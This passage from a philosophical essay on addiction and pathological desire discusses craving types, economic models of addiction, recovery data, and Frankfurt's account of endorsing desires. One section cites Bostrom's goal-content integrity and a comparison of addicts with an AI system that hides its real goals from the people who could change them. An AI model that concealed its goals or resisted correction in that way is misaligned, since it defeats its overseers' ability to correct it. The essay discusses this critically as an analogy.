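Pickard uses *cue-induced craving* for the heightened wanting, triggered by cues, that Holton and Berridge describe. The person may be unable to say why she wants the drug. Pickard's example is the writer Tove Ditlevsen, who was recovering from opioid addiction when she noticed a lit pharmacy window. She felt a longing for pills growing and was horrified, because she wanted nothing to do with it. In its pure form, this kind of craving best fits the charge of disproportion, because the person may gain nothing except getting what she craves.

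In *goal-focused craving*, the person wants the drug for its effects, and pleasure is only one of them. Drugs can also relieve pain, fear, boredom and loneliness, make it easier to talk to people, or give someone the energy to work. Pickard cites a study by David Epstein and colleagues of people addicted to both heroin and cocaine. Cocaine use was linked to good moods and good news, and heroin use to sadness, anger and bad news. Many addicted people also live with poverty, isolation or mental illness. Tolerance may reduce the pleasure they get from a drug without removing its other effects.

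People crave a drug in this way only after they learn from experience what it can do. Some hospital patients become dependent on opioid painkillers without knowing it, and when they go home and enter withdrawal, they think they have flu. They feel awful and a dose would bring them great relief, but they do not crave one, which is the reverse of disproportion.

Hidden benefits can make a desire much less disproportionate than it looks. In the invented example, an outsider who counted only pleasure might value the dose at four hours of work. If it also gave the man relief from fear worth 30 hours, the benefit would be 34 and the gap would shrink from 36 to 6. Someone who knew about the relief might still say that he could get it with less work. Pickard suggests finding out what a drug does for a person and then looking for a substitute, such as methadone for withdrawal or therapy for distress.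 If the substitute works as well, the extra benefit of heroin is small. But a man without access to treatment has no such substitute. If a clinic opened, his craving could become disproportionate even though the craving itself had not changed.

An outsider can badly misjudge how much a pain patient benefits from a drug. Pickard describes how American doctors, after years of overprescribing opioids, suddenly stopped many patients' prescriptions. This caused withdrawal, brought back severe pain and pushed people towards buying opioids on the street. Pickard holds that the same drug at the same dose can improve a person's life wherever it comes from. Someone who saw only the purchases could easily mistake such a patient for an addict, although the drug may allow her to sleep, work and enjoy her family's company.

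In *attachment-based craving*, the drug matters to the person somewhat as a friend or lover does. Pickard quotes the writer Cheryl Strayed, for whom thinking of heroin was like remembering someone she had loved intensely and had to live without. Because the craving is for the drug itself, an alternative that relieved the same pain would not fully replace the drug. The person might still grieve for the old life, which could also explain why some people relapse long after they stop.

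Wonderly, in *Attachment, Addiction, and Vices of Valuing*, defines attachment more exactly. Someone is attached to a thing if she has a lasting desire to engage with it, nothing else can take its place, and her sense of security, meaning her confidence in her well-being and her ability to cope, depends on it. Wonderly considers the objection that heroin does not fit this definition, because a user does not care which batch he gets and might give up heroin for a more pleasing drug. The point about batches is weak, since Wonderly also allows attachment to activities such as running, and a runner need not care about one particular run. The point about better drugs is stronger, because a user who would happily switch is not attached to heroin.

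In *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, Pickard (2026) argues that people who see themselves as addicts may also value that identity and keep using drugs partly to preserve it. Her evidence mostly links a non-addict identity to staying abstinent. The psychologist Robert West asked long-term smokers who had quit that week whether they were smokers or ex-smokers, and half said ex-smokers. Six months later, half of the self-described ex-smokers were still not smoking, while everyone in the other group had started again. The study was informal, and the people who called themselves ex-smokers may have been less dependent to begin with. Pickard mentions larger studies with similar findings.

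If security and identity count as benefits, some heroin cravings are less disproportionate than they look, and much the same is true of love. Pickard does see a difference between the two, because drugs cannot love anyone back and nobody cares about a drug for its own sake, as we care about other people. She also does not think hidden benefits always outweigh the harms, since she describes addiction as drug use that goes profoundly against a person's good. The man in the opening example may miss heroin as he would an old friend and still judge that it is not worth losing his marriage.

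### Measuring the gap in phone use

Economists have tried to measure such a gap in phone use. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) assume that when the time comes, people act as if an hour on social media were worth more than they thought it was when planning ahead. They call the difference temptation and write it as γ.

Suppose a woman planning her evening values the first hour on her phone at $3, the second at $1 and the third at −$1, because by then she would rather be asleep. She plans to stop after two hours. If γ is $1.50, the third hour seems worth 50 cents when it arrives, so she carries on. In terms of our definition, γ is the gap in dollars between the strength of her desire and its benefit, as she judged that benefit when planning. The gap is the same for every hour, but it changes what she does only in the third.

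In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly offered a quarter of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Independently of this offer, they gave 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override it immediately.

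People with the bonus used the apps 56 minutes less a day, or 39%. They still used them 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, which suggests that the use was partly habit. People with the limit tool cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, though nobody paid them to set limits. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, presumably because they expected that without it they would use their phones more than they thought best.

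From these results Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total for these apps. This is more than twice the direct effect of the limits, because in their model each extra hour today also makes people want more tomorrow. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The time limits removed all temptation. If they removed only some of it, the true effect is larger.
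- Demand for the apps follows a straight line, and habits fade at a constant rate.
- One person's use does not affect another's. If people use social media more because their friends do, the effect across the whole population is larger.

The participants were also volunteers, studied in the first months of the pandemic. Reweighting the sample to resemble the American population increased the estimated effect of self-control problems. But the surveys led people through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, and the researchers expect that offering the tool alone would have had less effect.

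A deeper assumption is that the earlier judgement is the right one. Someone who plans her evening at breakfast may underestimate how much she will enjoy talking to her friends. If the benchmark is pleasure, there is less evidence that people were using their phones too much. The bonus raised an overall measure of well-being slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration. There was no statistically significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

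*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief that still relies on the 2020 experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The brief also includes a 2025 study in which giving up Facebook or Instagram for an additional five weeks improved a similar measure of well-being by only about 0.05 standard deviations. Short videos have become much more popular since 2020, so the original estimate may not describe how people use social media now.

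The brief also estimates that overuse costs each person about $4.62 over three weeks. At 48 minutes of overuse a day, that is less than 30 cents an hour. Across 254 million American users, the total is about $20.3 billion a year, while other estimates put the benefit to users of a single platform at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. A person can therefore be right to want social media and still want the last hour of it each evening more than that hour is worth.

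## Self-perpetuation: how a desire maintains and protects itself

In Allcott and colleagues' model of phone use, each extra hour today makes a person want more tomorrow. Heroin craving may differ from ordinary appetite in a similar way. Eating ends the starving woman's hunger, at least for a few hours, but taking heroin may leave the man wanting it more than before.

A *self-perpetuating* desire causes its own continuation or growth, as when scratching a mosquito bite irritates the skin and the itch comes back worse. We can check whether a desire is self-perpetuating by asking how strong it would have become if the person had not acted on it.

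A desire is *self-protecting* if it leads a person to do, notice or ignore things in ways that keep it strong against whatever would weaken it, such as evidence, rival desires or treatment. For example, a desire to drink is self-protecting if it leads the drinker to throw away a letter from a clinic. The desire to scratch a mosquito bite is not self-protecting, because it doesn't lead people to avoid cream that would relieve the itch.

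Some desires persist without perpetuating themselves. The man in the opening example has not used heroin since the spring, so his craving may not depend on anything he is doing now. It may just be fading slowly. Insulation also differs from self-protection. An insulated craving survives the person's belief that acting on it is bad, but it need not lead the person to avoid that belief.

### A stock of past use

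Becker and Murphy developed what became the standard economic model of self-perpetuation in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). They represent the lasting effects of past consumption by a single number, the stock. Consumption adds to the stock, and part of the stock fades over time. On their definition, a person is potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. This requires past consumption to raise the marginal value of present consumption (the value of one more dose, drink or concert).

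In an example with invented numbers, each dose of a drug adds 1 to a woman's stock, and half the stock fades every month. If she starts the month with a stock of S and has taken c doses since, one more dose is worth S − c to her. The money and trouble each dose takes are worth 2 to her, so she stops when the next dose is worth only 2. She therefore takes S − 2 doses a month, though never fewer than zero, and she cannot get more than ten. The table shows her monthly use from three starting stocks, allowing part doses.

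| Starting stock | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 10 |

Two doses a month is an *unstable* level. She can stay there only if her stock is exactly 4, and any small change sends her towards either ten doses or none. Ten doses a month is a *stable* level. Her stock settles at 20, and if she takes only eight doses one month, she goes back to ten the next. Becker and Murphy use unstable levels to explain why most people consume either a lot or almost none of highly addictive goods such as cigarettes and cocaine, rather than regular small amounts.

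A single bad month can also make a permanent difference. Suppose the woman has a stock of 3 and is on her way to quitting, but during her divorce she takes four doses in a month instead of one. Her stock rises to 5.5, and her use then climbs to ten doses a month even though the divorce is over. Becker and Murphy suggest that stress during the Vietnam War hooked some American soldiers on drugs in this way, though they note that most of those soldiers ended their addiction after coming home.

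Ending the addiction requires a large change. If she is taking ten doses a month and then spends two months in hospital without the drug, her stock falls from 20 to 5, which is still high enough for her use to climb back to ten. After a third month, her stock would be 2.5, and her use would gradually fall towards zero. This resembles Becker and Murphy's conclusion that strong addictions end only when people stop abruptly.

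The woman in the example thinks only about the current month, while Becker and Murphy's addict also weighs the future harm from each dose when deciding how much to use. If that harm grows quickly enough with her stock, she may use less after heavy past use, even though each dose is worth more to her. So addiction in their sense requires that past use raise the marginal value of a dose, but it also depends on how much she cares about the future and how quickly the stock fades.

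### The rational addict and the evidence

Becker and Murphy claim that even strong addictions are usually rational, because addicts foresee how their present use will affect them and follow the plan that is best for them overall. Critics objected that this implied addicts were happy. Becker and Murphy replied that divorce, bereavement and other unhappy events often cause addiction, and that the addicts would be even unhappier without the drug. This explains how a rational addict can be miserable, but not why so many addicts try to quit, fail and regret having started.

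Henden, Melberg and Røgeberg (2013), in *Addiction*, object that the planning is implausible. Someone deciding whether to light a cigarette would have to consider future taxes, uncertain health risks and the effect of smoking on her own later tastes. In experiments, educated people offered real money to solve investment problems with the same structure generally failed to find the best solution. Smokers' stated beliefs about the delayed effects of smoking also contradict the beliefs the theory assumes they hold. And changing assumptions that nobody can measure can make the theory predict rising, falling or cyclical use, so its fit with an addict's behaviour is weak evidence for it.

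The more modest claim that smokers look ahead has better evidence. In *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, Gruber and Köszegi studied the months between American states' passing a cigarette tax increase and the date it took effect, and found that smoking fell before the price rose. But people who look ahead may still fail to follow their plans. Gruber and Köszegi therefore kept the stock of past use from Becker and Murphy's model but gave smokers a bias towards the present, so that they keep planning to quit and then put it off. Their data could not distinguish the two models, which have different implications for whether smokers are serving their own interests. They estimated the harm that smokers do to their own future selves at about $30 a pack, and in their model the government should tax cigarettes partly for that reason.

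Piccoli and Tiezzi (2023), in *Eggs When Young, Chicken When Old*, later tested for this bias using Russian survey data and did not find it in either young or adult smokers. But they found that smokers aged 21 or under gave the next period's well-being only 54% as much weight as the present's, compared with 97% for adults aged 30 to 65. If people care much more about the future as they get older, someone can stick to a plan made at 18 and still regret it at 40.

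The usual statistical test of the theory can also make consumption that is merely steady look self-perpetuating. Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied it to national or regional totals for milk, eggs and oranges, and all three looked addictive. Totals like these change slowly, so this year's consumption predicts next year's even if drinking milk never makes anyone want more of it. A different form of the test may avoid this problem, but steady use alone doesn't show that a desire perpetuates itself.

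Røgeberg (2020), in *Addiction Classics*, concludes that the theory succeeded as a contribution to the study of rational choice but is not a useful explanation of real addiction or a good guide to whether addicts are better off. We can accept this and still keep the idea of a stock of past use, because the woman in the example gets stuck at ten doses a month without planning anything.

### How use weakens its rivals

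Past drug use can strengthen the desire for more in several ways. Sensitisation makes cues more powerful, physical dependence makes going without the drug more painful, and use can make everything else less attractive. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner describe addicts who lose interest in food, sex and their old friends. They cite brain research suggesting that an addicted person's reward system responds less to ordinary pleasures.

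Losing other pleasures can keep someone using a drug even if the drug is also getting worse. Suppose a day with the drug is at first worth 10 to a man and a day without it is worth 8. After a year of use, the figures are 5 and 3. The drug is still the better choice by 2 points each day, but he would have been better off with a year of days worth 8. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, argues that people with addictions choose what is best given their options today, and that those choices make their later options worse. He points out that ordinary people make the same mistake in laboratory experiments, so the mistake need not involve a disease.

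It is less clear how often other pleasures fade. Cocaine-addicted people in the study Pickard cites still rated food and sex above drugs in general. Heyman describes an experiment in which rats switched from cocaine to saccharin with a probability of about 0.85, however much cocaine they had taken. If cocaine had steadily reduced the rats' pleasure in saccharin, the heaviest users should have switched less often.

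A person's circumstances can change even if his capacity for pleasure does not. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner suggest that belonging to a drug culture strengthens a user's tie to the drug and separates him from people who might help him stop, which is why recovery programmes try to give him different friends. Someone who sells drugs to pay for his own may also lose his income if he quits. Heyman reports that people who quit often mention money problems and their families' respect, and that single people stay addicted longer. If the man in the opening example loses his marriage and his job because of heroin, he may therefore lose two of his best reasons to stop.

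These changes count as self-perpetuation because drug use causes them and they make further use more likely. Insofar as they weaken competing desires, they also count as self-protection, even if nobody intends them.

### Attention, reasoning and deception

Someone can know all the reasons against using a drug and still not think of them when deciding whether to use it. Burdman argues in *The role of attentional biases in addictive decision-making* that when addicts deliberate, considerations in favour of the drug come to mind more easily and hold their attention longer. A man standing outside his old dealer's house may think about how cold and tired he is and how quickly heroin would help. He could recall his employer's warning if asked, but it doesn't occur to him, so it doesn't affect his decision.

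On this account, the man can be choosing deliberately and responding to reasons, without changing his mind about how much his job matters. Burdman's evidence comes from studies of how drug-related sights capture attention and how thoughts about drugs stay in working memory. He accepts that this evidence is indirect but thinks that together it makes a strong case. The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, also base a theory of addiction on the idea that attention can affect behaviour independently of people's preferences.

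Past use can also affect how someone reasons about the future. In *Intertemporal Bargaining in Habit*, Ainslie (2017) asks why addictions become entrenched when other activities change as soon as they stop being rewarding. He starts from *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward is roughly inversely proportional to its delay. Suppose a woman values a drink at 6 and a clear head the next morning at 10, and discounts each by dividing it by one plus the number of days she must wait. Five days ahead, the drink is worth 6/6 = 1 and the clear head 10/7 = 1.43, so she plans to stay sober. On the night, the drink is worth 6 and the clear head 10/2 = 5, so she drinks.

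She can resist if she treats tonight as a test of what she will do on later nights. If she thinks tonight's choice will also settle the next three nights, the four drinks are worth 6 + 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 12.5 to her now, and the four clear mornings are worth 5 + 3.33 + 2.5 + 2 = 12.83, so she stays sober. But after several lapses she may no longer believe that abstaining tonight means she will abstain tomorrow. She then compares only tonight's drink, worth 6, with tomorrow's clear morning, worth 5, so she drinks. Each drink gives her more evidence that she will drink again. Ainslie regards this as an ordinary process of self-control, which can fail in one part of a person's life while working well elsewhere.

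Addicts also deceive people who might intervene. Mir-Montazeri, a doctor, describes a composite patient called Dave who becomes homeless after fights with his family about heroin. He repeatedly comes home in tears, persuades them that he has changed, and leaves a few days later with whatever he can steal. She and Kirchner say that addicts seem prone to lying only when they can gain something by it.

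Dave's lies mainly protect his supply of heroin, and they protect his desire only indirectly, by letting him keep using. Avoiding treatment is a clearer case of self-protection if he avoids it because it might stop him from wanting heroin. Heyman reports that in one large survey, only 16% of Americans who currently met the criteria for dependence were in treatment, even counting self-help groups. The other 84% were not necessarily protecting their desire, since some may have been unable to afford treatment and others may not have thought they had a problem. Burdman mentions evidence that some addicted people are unaware of their addiction or its worst effects. Such unawareness can keep a desire going without any deception.

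### Most addictions end

Heyman finds that most people recover from addiction, whereas we might expect few to recover if addictive desires maintained themselves as well as these accounts suggest. He uses a study by Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, based on interviews with a representative sample of more than 42,000 Americans. Among people who had ever been dependent on cocaine, half were no longer dependent four years after their dependence began. The same took six years for cannabis and sixteen for alcohol. Since dependence on illegal drugs usually starts at around 20, most people who become dependent on them have stopped by 30.

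Heyman also argues that about the same proportion of the remaining addicts quit each year, however long they have been addicted. With these half-lives, about 16% would quit cocaine each year, 11% cannabis and 4% alcohol. If each year of use entrenched the desire further, the rate should fall. The survey figures do not cover heroin separately, but Heyman cites an earlier study that followed heroin addicts and found that their chance of stopping stayed the same over time.

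A constant rate of quitting is compatible with a desire that feeds itself up to a limit. In the numerical example, the woman's stock stops growing once she reaches ten doses a month, so quitting need be no harder in her tenth year at that level than in her second. But the rate can't be exactly constant for everyone. A half-life of six years would leave only about 2% of people dependent on cannabis after 35 years, whereas Heyman says about 8% were still heavy users well into their fifties. Some people seem to have much more trouble quitting than the average user.

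Doctors tend to see those people. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner say most patients relapse within ten years of successful treatment. Heyman's response to such claims is that patients are an unusual group. Until the mid-1970s, nearly all studies of addicts followed people who had been in treatment, often in American prison hospitals. Many had poor work histories and long arrest records, and they had less education than average and were less likely to be married. Heyman says people with this kind of background are less likely to quit.

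Surveys, however, may overstate recovery because they can miss addicts who have died or who refuse to be interviewed, and because people who have stopped may relapse after the interview. Heyman considers these problems too small to change the overall pattern. He also argues that people are not simply switching drugs, because dependence on any illegal drug becomes much less common with age.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as recovery. *Is Recovery from Cannabis Dependence Possible?* analyses a Canadian survey in which 72% of people who had once been dependent on cannabis were in remission. Only 53% of the formerly dependent group were free of all addictions, mental illness and suicidal thoughts, compared with 92% of people who had never been dependent. Cannabis may not have caused the difference, since the two groups also differed in income and childhood hardship. *Recovery From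 DSM–IV Alcohol Dependence* (Dawson, Grant and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes people who abstain from those who have no symptoms but still drink at risky levels, a difference that a single remission rate can hide.

None of these surveys measures desire directly. The man in the opening example would have counted as in remission after a year without heroin, even if he still crossed the road to avoid his dealer's house. The data show that a self-perpetuating pattern of use usually ends, but some people who stop may still be resisting the desire.

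### Music, exercise, friendship and love

Many good desires are self-perpetuating too. Becker and Murphy say that people become addicted, in the literal sense, to music, jogging, religion and other people. The table gives invented values for a day with and without the thing someone wants, before they have ever experienced it and a year later.

| Desire | First day, without | First day, with | A year later, without | A year later, with |
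|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | 0 | 5 | −8 | −2 |
| Music | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| A friend's company | 0 | 2 | −3 | 6 |

In every row, experience raises the marginal value, from 5 to 6 for heroin, from 2 to 6 for music and from 2 to 9 for friendship. But experience with heroin makes days both with and without it worse, while experience with music makes the days with it better. Becker and Murphy call an addiction harmful if past consumption lowers a person's well-being or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them. Friendship does some of both, because a person who loses a friend may be lonelier than before they met. To tell whether a self-perpetuating desire is harmful, we need to know how well the person's life goes when they have what they want, as well as how bad it is to go without.

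Exercise is a less obvious example than music. Ainslie counts daily jogging as a good habit, meaning one that takes effort and may be hard to restart after a missed day. He adds that people may feel a slight rush of pleasure when something outside their control stops them from keeping a good habit. A jogger who is glad when a thunderstorm cancels her run has a practice that keeps itself going, but her desire to run may not have grown much.

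Even the desire for air can perpetuate itself in the wrong place. *The protein partitioning model of body composition* describes someone in a room full of carbon monoxide, which reduces how much oxygen the blood can carry. Each breath worsens the oxygen shortage, which strengthens the urge to breathe. There is nothing wrong with the desire to breathe, and the person just needs to leave the room.

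Love can both perpetuate and protect itself. People who have just fallen in love may think about each other constantly, see less of their friends and ignore sensible warnings. Parents often become more attached to a child by looking after him, and most would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about him. If self-protection were enough to make a desire pathological, parental love would be among the most pathological desires.

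### Goals that are worth protecting

The parent who refuses the pill has a good reason, because she would look after her child less well if she stopped caring about him. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any agent with goals has a similar reason to keep them, because it is less likely to achieve its present goals if they change. He called this aim *goal-content integrity*. It is among the aims he thought useful for a wide range of goals, along with acquiring resources and improving technology.

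Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner compare addicts with an imagined AI system that pursues a single worthless goal. They argue that addicts pursue three of the five useful aims on Bostrom's list, but not greater intelligence. Addicts also pretend to share the goals of families and doctors whose help they need. Researchers worry that an AI system might likewise hide its real goals from the people who could change those goals.

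The comparison suggests that self-protection is less a symptom of disease than something we should expect from anyone who wants something badly. But Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner recognise its limits. They doubt that individual addicts protect their goals intentionally. Addicts also don't seem to face an immediate threat of having their goals changed, which would give an AI system a reason to hide its goals. And addiction tends to impair people's thinking, which limits the harm they can do, whereas an AI system need not be impaired in this way.

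Bostrom's argument explains some forms of self-protection better than others. The persecuted poet may hide his manuscripts from the police, as Dave hides his heroin from his parents, because each wants to keep what he values. But having a goal does not usually give someone a reason to forget or overlook relevant facts. A parent who cares about her child wants to know if he is ill. If the man in the opening example forgets his employer's warning whenever he is near heroin, his craving is interfering with his pursuit of almost everything else he wants. This kind of self-protection is more suspicious than hiding things from others, though people in love are prone to it too.

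### Would the desire outlast the good?

Ainslie observes that other activities change when their rewards change, which suggests a more precise test. We could call a desire suspect if it would persist even if it no longer brought about any good the person cares about. Getting what one wants cannot count as such a good, or every satisfied desire would pass. We must also allow time for the desire to fade, perhaps a year, and assume the person has noticed that the good is gone.

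Doctors can sometimes run something close to this test. Naltrexone blocks the receptors through which opioids normally cause euphoria. If a heroin user took it reliably and still craved heroin a year later, his craving would not depend on the euphoria. It might depend on something else he valued, such as the company of other users, so the test would be incomplete. For most desires, we can only estimate what would happen.

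| Case | Would the desire persist? | Does the test give the usual verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger in a famine | Yes, if food no longer nourished her | No |
| Love of one's child | Yes, if nothing could help the child | Only if loving him counts as a good |
| Grief for the dead | Yes, since it already secures nothing | No |
| The persecuted poet | Probably not, if he came to think his poems worthless | Yes |
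| Morning coffee | Probably not for long | Yes |
| An acquired taste for music | Probably not, if she stopped enjoying it | Yes |
| Opioids for acute pain | Usually not, once the leg had healed | Yes |
| Compulsive phone checking | Perhaps for a while | The usual verdict is disputed |
| The unwilling heroin addict | Often, if cues cause the craving | Usually |
| The willing heroin addict | Often, if cues cause the craving | The usual verdict is disputed |

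The test gives the right result for desires for music, coffee and pain relief, which might seem pathological if we considered only self-perpetuation and dependence. It also treats the two heroin addicts alike if their cravings work in the same way, whatever either thinks of his own craving. But it misses some unwilling addicts. Someone who takes heroin only because it relieves his sadness might lose interest if it stopped doing so. His desire could still be far stronger than that relief warrants, and he could still lose his job because of it.

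The test's result for hunger depends on how we describe the desire. If bread stopped nourishing the starving woman but soup still did, she would soon stop wanting bread in particular. If no food nourished her, she would still be hungry, and the test would wrongly flag her hunger. It also flags grief, which persists even though the dead cannot return.

We could exclude both cases by requiring that the desire persist because the person has acted on it. The woman's hunger comes from her body's need for food, and a widow can miss her husband without having done anything to strengthen her longing. The craving of a man who has used heroin for six years meets the condition because his use created it. So does a desire for revenge that a man has sustained through twenty years of plotting, if he would continue the feud even after it stopped giving him any satisfaction.

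Parental love remains a problem for the amended test. A mother who has nursed her son for ten years may love him more because of it, and she would go on loving him even if she could no longer help him. The test flags her love unless loving him is itself a good she cares about. If we allow that, a willing addict can say that wanting heroin is itself a good he cares about, and the test won't flag his craving either.

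## Endorsement: whether the person wants to have the desire

If a willing addict can defend his craving by saying that he cares about having it, perhaps we should ask people directly whether they want the desires they have. Most parents want to love their children, while the man in the opening example does not want to crave heroin. Asking requires no theory of benefit or knowledge of dopamine, and it lets people decide which of their desires are a problem.

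The idea owes most to Harry Frankfurt, who in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguished wanting to do something from wanting to have a desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their desire for the drug so that he can understand them better. The doctor does not want to take the drug, and may even make sure that he can't. He has a *second-order desire*, a desire about a desire, but he lacks a *second-order volition*, Frankfurt's term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Endorsement includes such a volition, so the doctor would not endorse the craving he hopes to have.

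### Three addicts

Frankfurt compares three people with the same physical addiction, none of whom ever manages to resist the drug. The *unwilling addict* hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt says that by siding with that desire, the addict makes it more truly his own, and can then meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug.

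The *willing addict* is delighted with his condition and would try to revive his craving if it began to fade. The unreflective addict, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, may think hard about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants his craving to move him to act.

Frankfurt was writing about free will rather than illness, and he did not propose rejection as a test of pathological desire. But his account suggests an argument for using it as one:

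1. If a person, on reflection, does not want to be moved by a desire, the desire is alien to her.
2. A desire is pathological if and only if it is alien to the person who has it.
3. People can tell us which desires they want to be moved by.
4. So we can find out which desires are pathological by asking.

This gives the right answer for the man outside his old dealer's house and for hunger. The starving woman wants food, and few people would want to lose their appetite for good. Watson (1975) points out in *Free Agency* that we may feel uneasy about a life in which tasteless capsules nourished us and we never felt hungry.

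The wanton is harder to classify because he neither endorses nor rejects his craving. If a desire is ordinary unless the person rejects it, his craving is ordinary, and so is a rat's craving for cocaine. If a desire is instead pathological unless the person endorses it, then a baby's hunger is pathological, and so are many desires that adults have never thought about, such as the desire for a morning coffee.

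### Why a desire about a desire should have authority

On Frankfurt's account, a second-order volition settles which desires are the person's own. Watson questions this because a second-order volition is just another desire, so adding it to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. Someone might not care which of his second-order desires wins, just as Frankfurt's wanton does not care which of his first-order desires wins.

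Appealing to higher-level desires does not help. Suppose the man wants to be rid of his craving but also wishes he cared less about being respectable. We can ask whether he wants to have that wish, then whether he wants to want to have it, and so on without end. Frankfurt anticipated this regress and answered that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so no further question arises. For example, a person who wants without reservation to concentrate on his work need not consider whether he wants to want this.

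Watson replies that this is arbitrary if it only means refusing to go any higher. He adds that if the decisive commitment is what matters, the levels are unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

Watson distinguishes what people want from what they value. Their values are the aims and principles they would say make up a good and defensible life, if they were calm and not deceiving themselves. He thinks people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, and then want to be moved by the desire to do it. On this view, the unwilling addict rejects his craving because he thinks that something else, such as his marriage, is worth more than heroin. This explains why his rejection matters, but it matters only as much as his opinion about marriage and heroin does. Frankfurt's second-order volitions need not rest on such an opinion, since he allows that people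 may form them capriciously and without serious thought.

### Shame about a harmless desire

People also reject desires that are not pathological. Watson describes a woman with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Neither sees anything good in what they want, but a person can have a brief, horrible urge without having a disorder. Requiring that the person also act on the desire would not solve the problem, because the man's craving for heroin would then stop being pathological whenever he resisted it.

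Shame causes a more serious problem for this argument. Suppose a man's family and church taught him that being gay is wicked. He prays for his attraction to men to disappear and never wants to be moved by it. By Frankfurt's standard, the attraction is as alien to him as the craving is to the unwilling addict, so the argument implies that it is pathological, even though the shame is what is hurting him.

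American psychiatrists once used a criterion much like this one. They stopped classifying homosexuality itself as a disorder in 1973, but their 1980 diagnostic manual included "ego-dystonic homosexuality", a diagnosis for people who were distressed by their homosexual desires and wanted to be rid of them. They dropped the diagnosis in 1987.

Watson has a partial answer. He observes that upbringing can leave people with attitudes that their judgement does not support, such as an aversion to divorce that persists when they see no reason to stay married. He does not count these attitudes as values, even if people express them in moral language and feel guilty for acting against them. So if the gay man no longer believes what his church taught, his lingering shame does not reflect his values.

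But if he still believes it, Watson's account also treats the attraction as alien. Watson imagines a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the devil's work and sees no reason to act on them. He contrasts this man with someone who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life but accepts that he is giving up something good. We cannot dismiss the first man's belief just because he learned it as a child, since the heroin user may also have learned as a child that a husband should be reliable.

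A heroin user who acts on his desire will probably lose his marriage and his job, but a gay man in a hostile town could lose both by acting on his. These losses therefore don't show that the heroin user has a better reason to reject his desire. *Pleasure and Addiction* reports Foddy and Savulescu's view that addicts suffer in significant part because other people strongly disapprove of them. In their own paper, Foddy and Savulescu argue that unwarranted value judgements in popular theories of addiction lead people to misread the evidence.

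Disapproval may explain much of the suffering, but not all of it. Even if everyone tolerated heroin, the man who craves it could still die of an overdose or be too preoccupied with the drug to look after his family, whereas the gay man would have little left to fear from his desire if everyone tolerated his being gay. To tell the two cases apart, we have to ask what harm would remain without the disapproval, and we can't learn that from whether either man wants to have his desire.

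### When a desire produces its own approval

The argument also implies that nothing is wrong with the willing addict's craving. That may be correct for someone like Keith Richards, if he has honestly weighed what drugs do for him and thinks they are worth it. It is less convincing if the craving itself causes the person's approval. We can call approval *captured* when it is caused by the desire being approved of.

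Philosophy Now's *Addicts Mythmakers and Philosophers* uses the story of Odysseus, who hears the Sirens and orders his men to sail towards their song, although he knows this will destroy them. The article compares his enchantment with temptation as Socrates and Plato understood it. On their view, someone who gives in to temptation does so willingly, because it seems best at that moment.

Heyman (2017) connects the same view with the familiar argument that people who return to a drug they want to give up must be compelled to do so. Capture can explain the relapse without compulsion, since the addict may change his mind about what is best and later change it back.

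Watson describes a temporary form of capture, in which a person thinks something is worthwhile only while he wants it. He contrasts this with hunger, because someone who has just eaten can still think it worthwhile to eat when hungry. We can therefore check for temporary capture by asking the person again once the desire has subsided. On the street where he used to buy heroin, the man may think that one dose would be reasonable after such a bad week. If he no longer thinks so the next morning, the craving was probably affecting his judgement.

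Lasting capture is harder to detect, because the person may approve of the desire even when they aren't feeling it. *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, a forum discussion from 2022, suggests how this might happen. One contributor observes that people deciding whether to go skiing or stay at home redescribe the options until the choice feels right, so staying at home goes from "warm and cozy" to "lazy and boring". This helps people stick to their values when tempted, but it also helps them rationalise. Someone who has used heroin for years could come to think of abstinence as dull and timid in the same way.

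Another contributor suggests that people's existing values influence which new ones they adopt. Someone who learned early not to steal may reject a moral theory that sometimes permits theft, or adopt a version that never does. The contributor proposes that this happens because brain circuits tend to influence behaviour in ways that keep those circuits in use. A critic in the discussion considers this a strong claim when simpler explanations are available. But if existing values do shape later judgements, good values can also lead people to approve of them. A mother may approve of loving her son largely because she loves him, and we would not want her to discount her approval for that reason.

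### Before, during and after

One way to avoid capture is to ask people before the desire begins or after it has gone. The table shows plausible answers to "Do you want to have this desire?" at different times.

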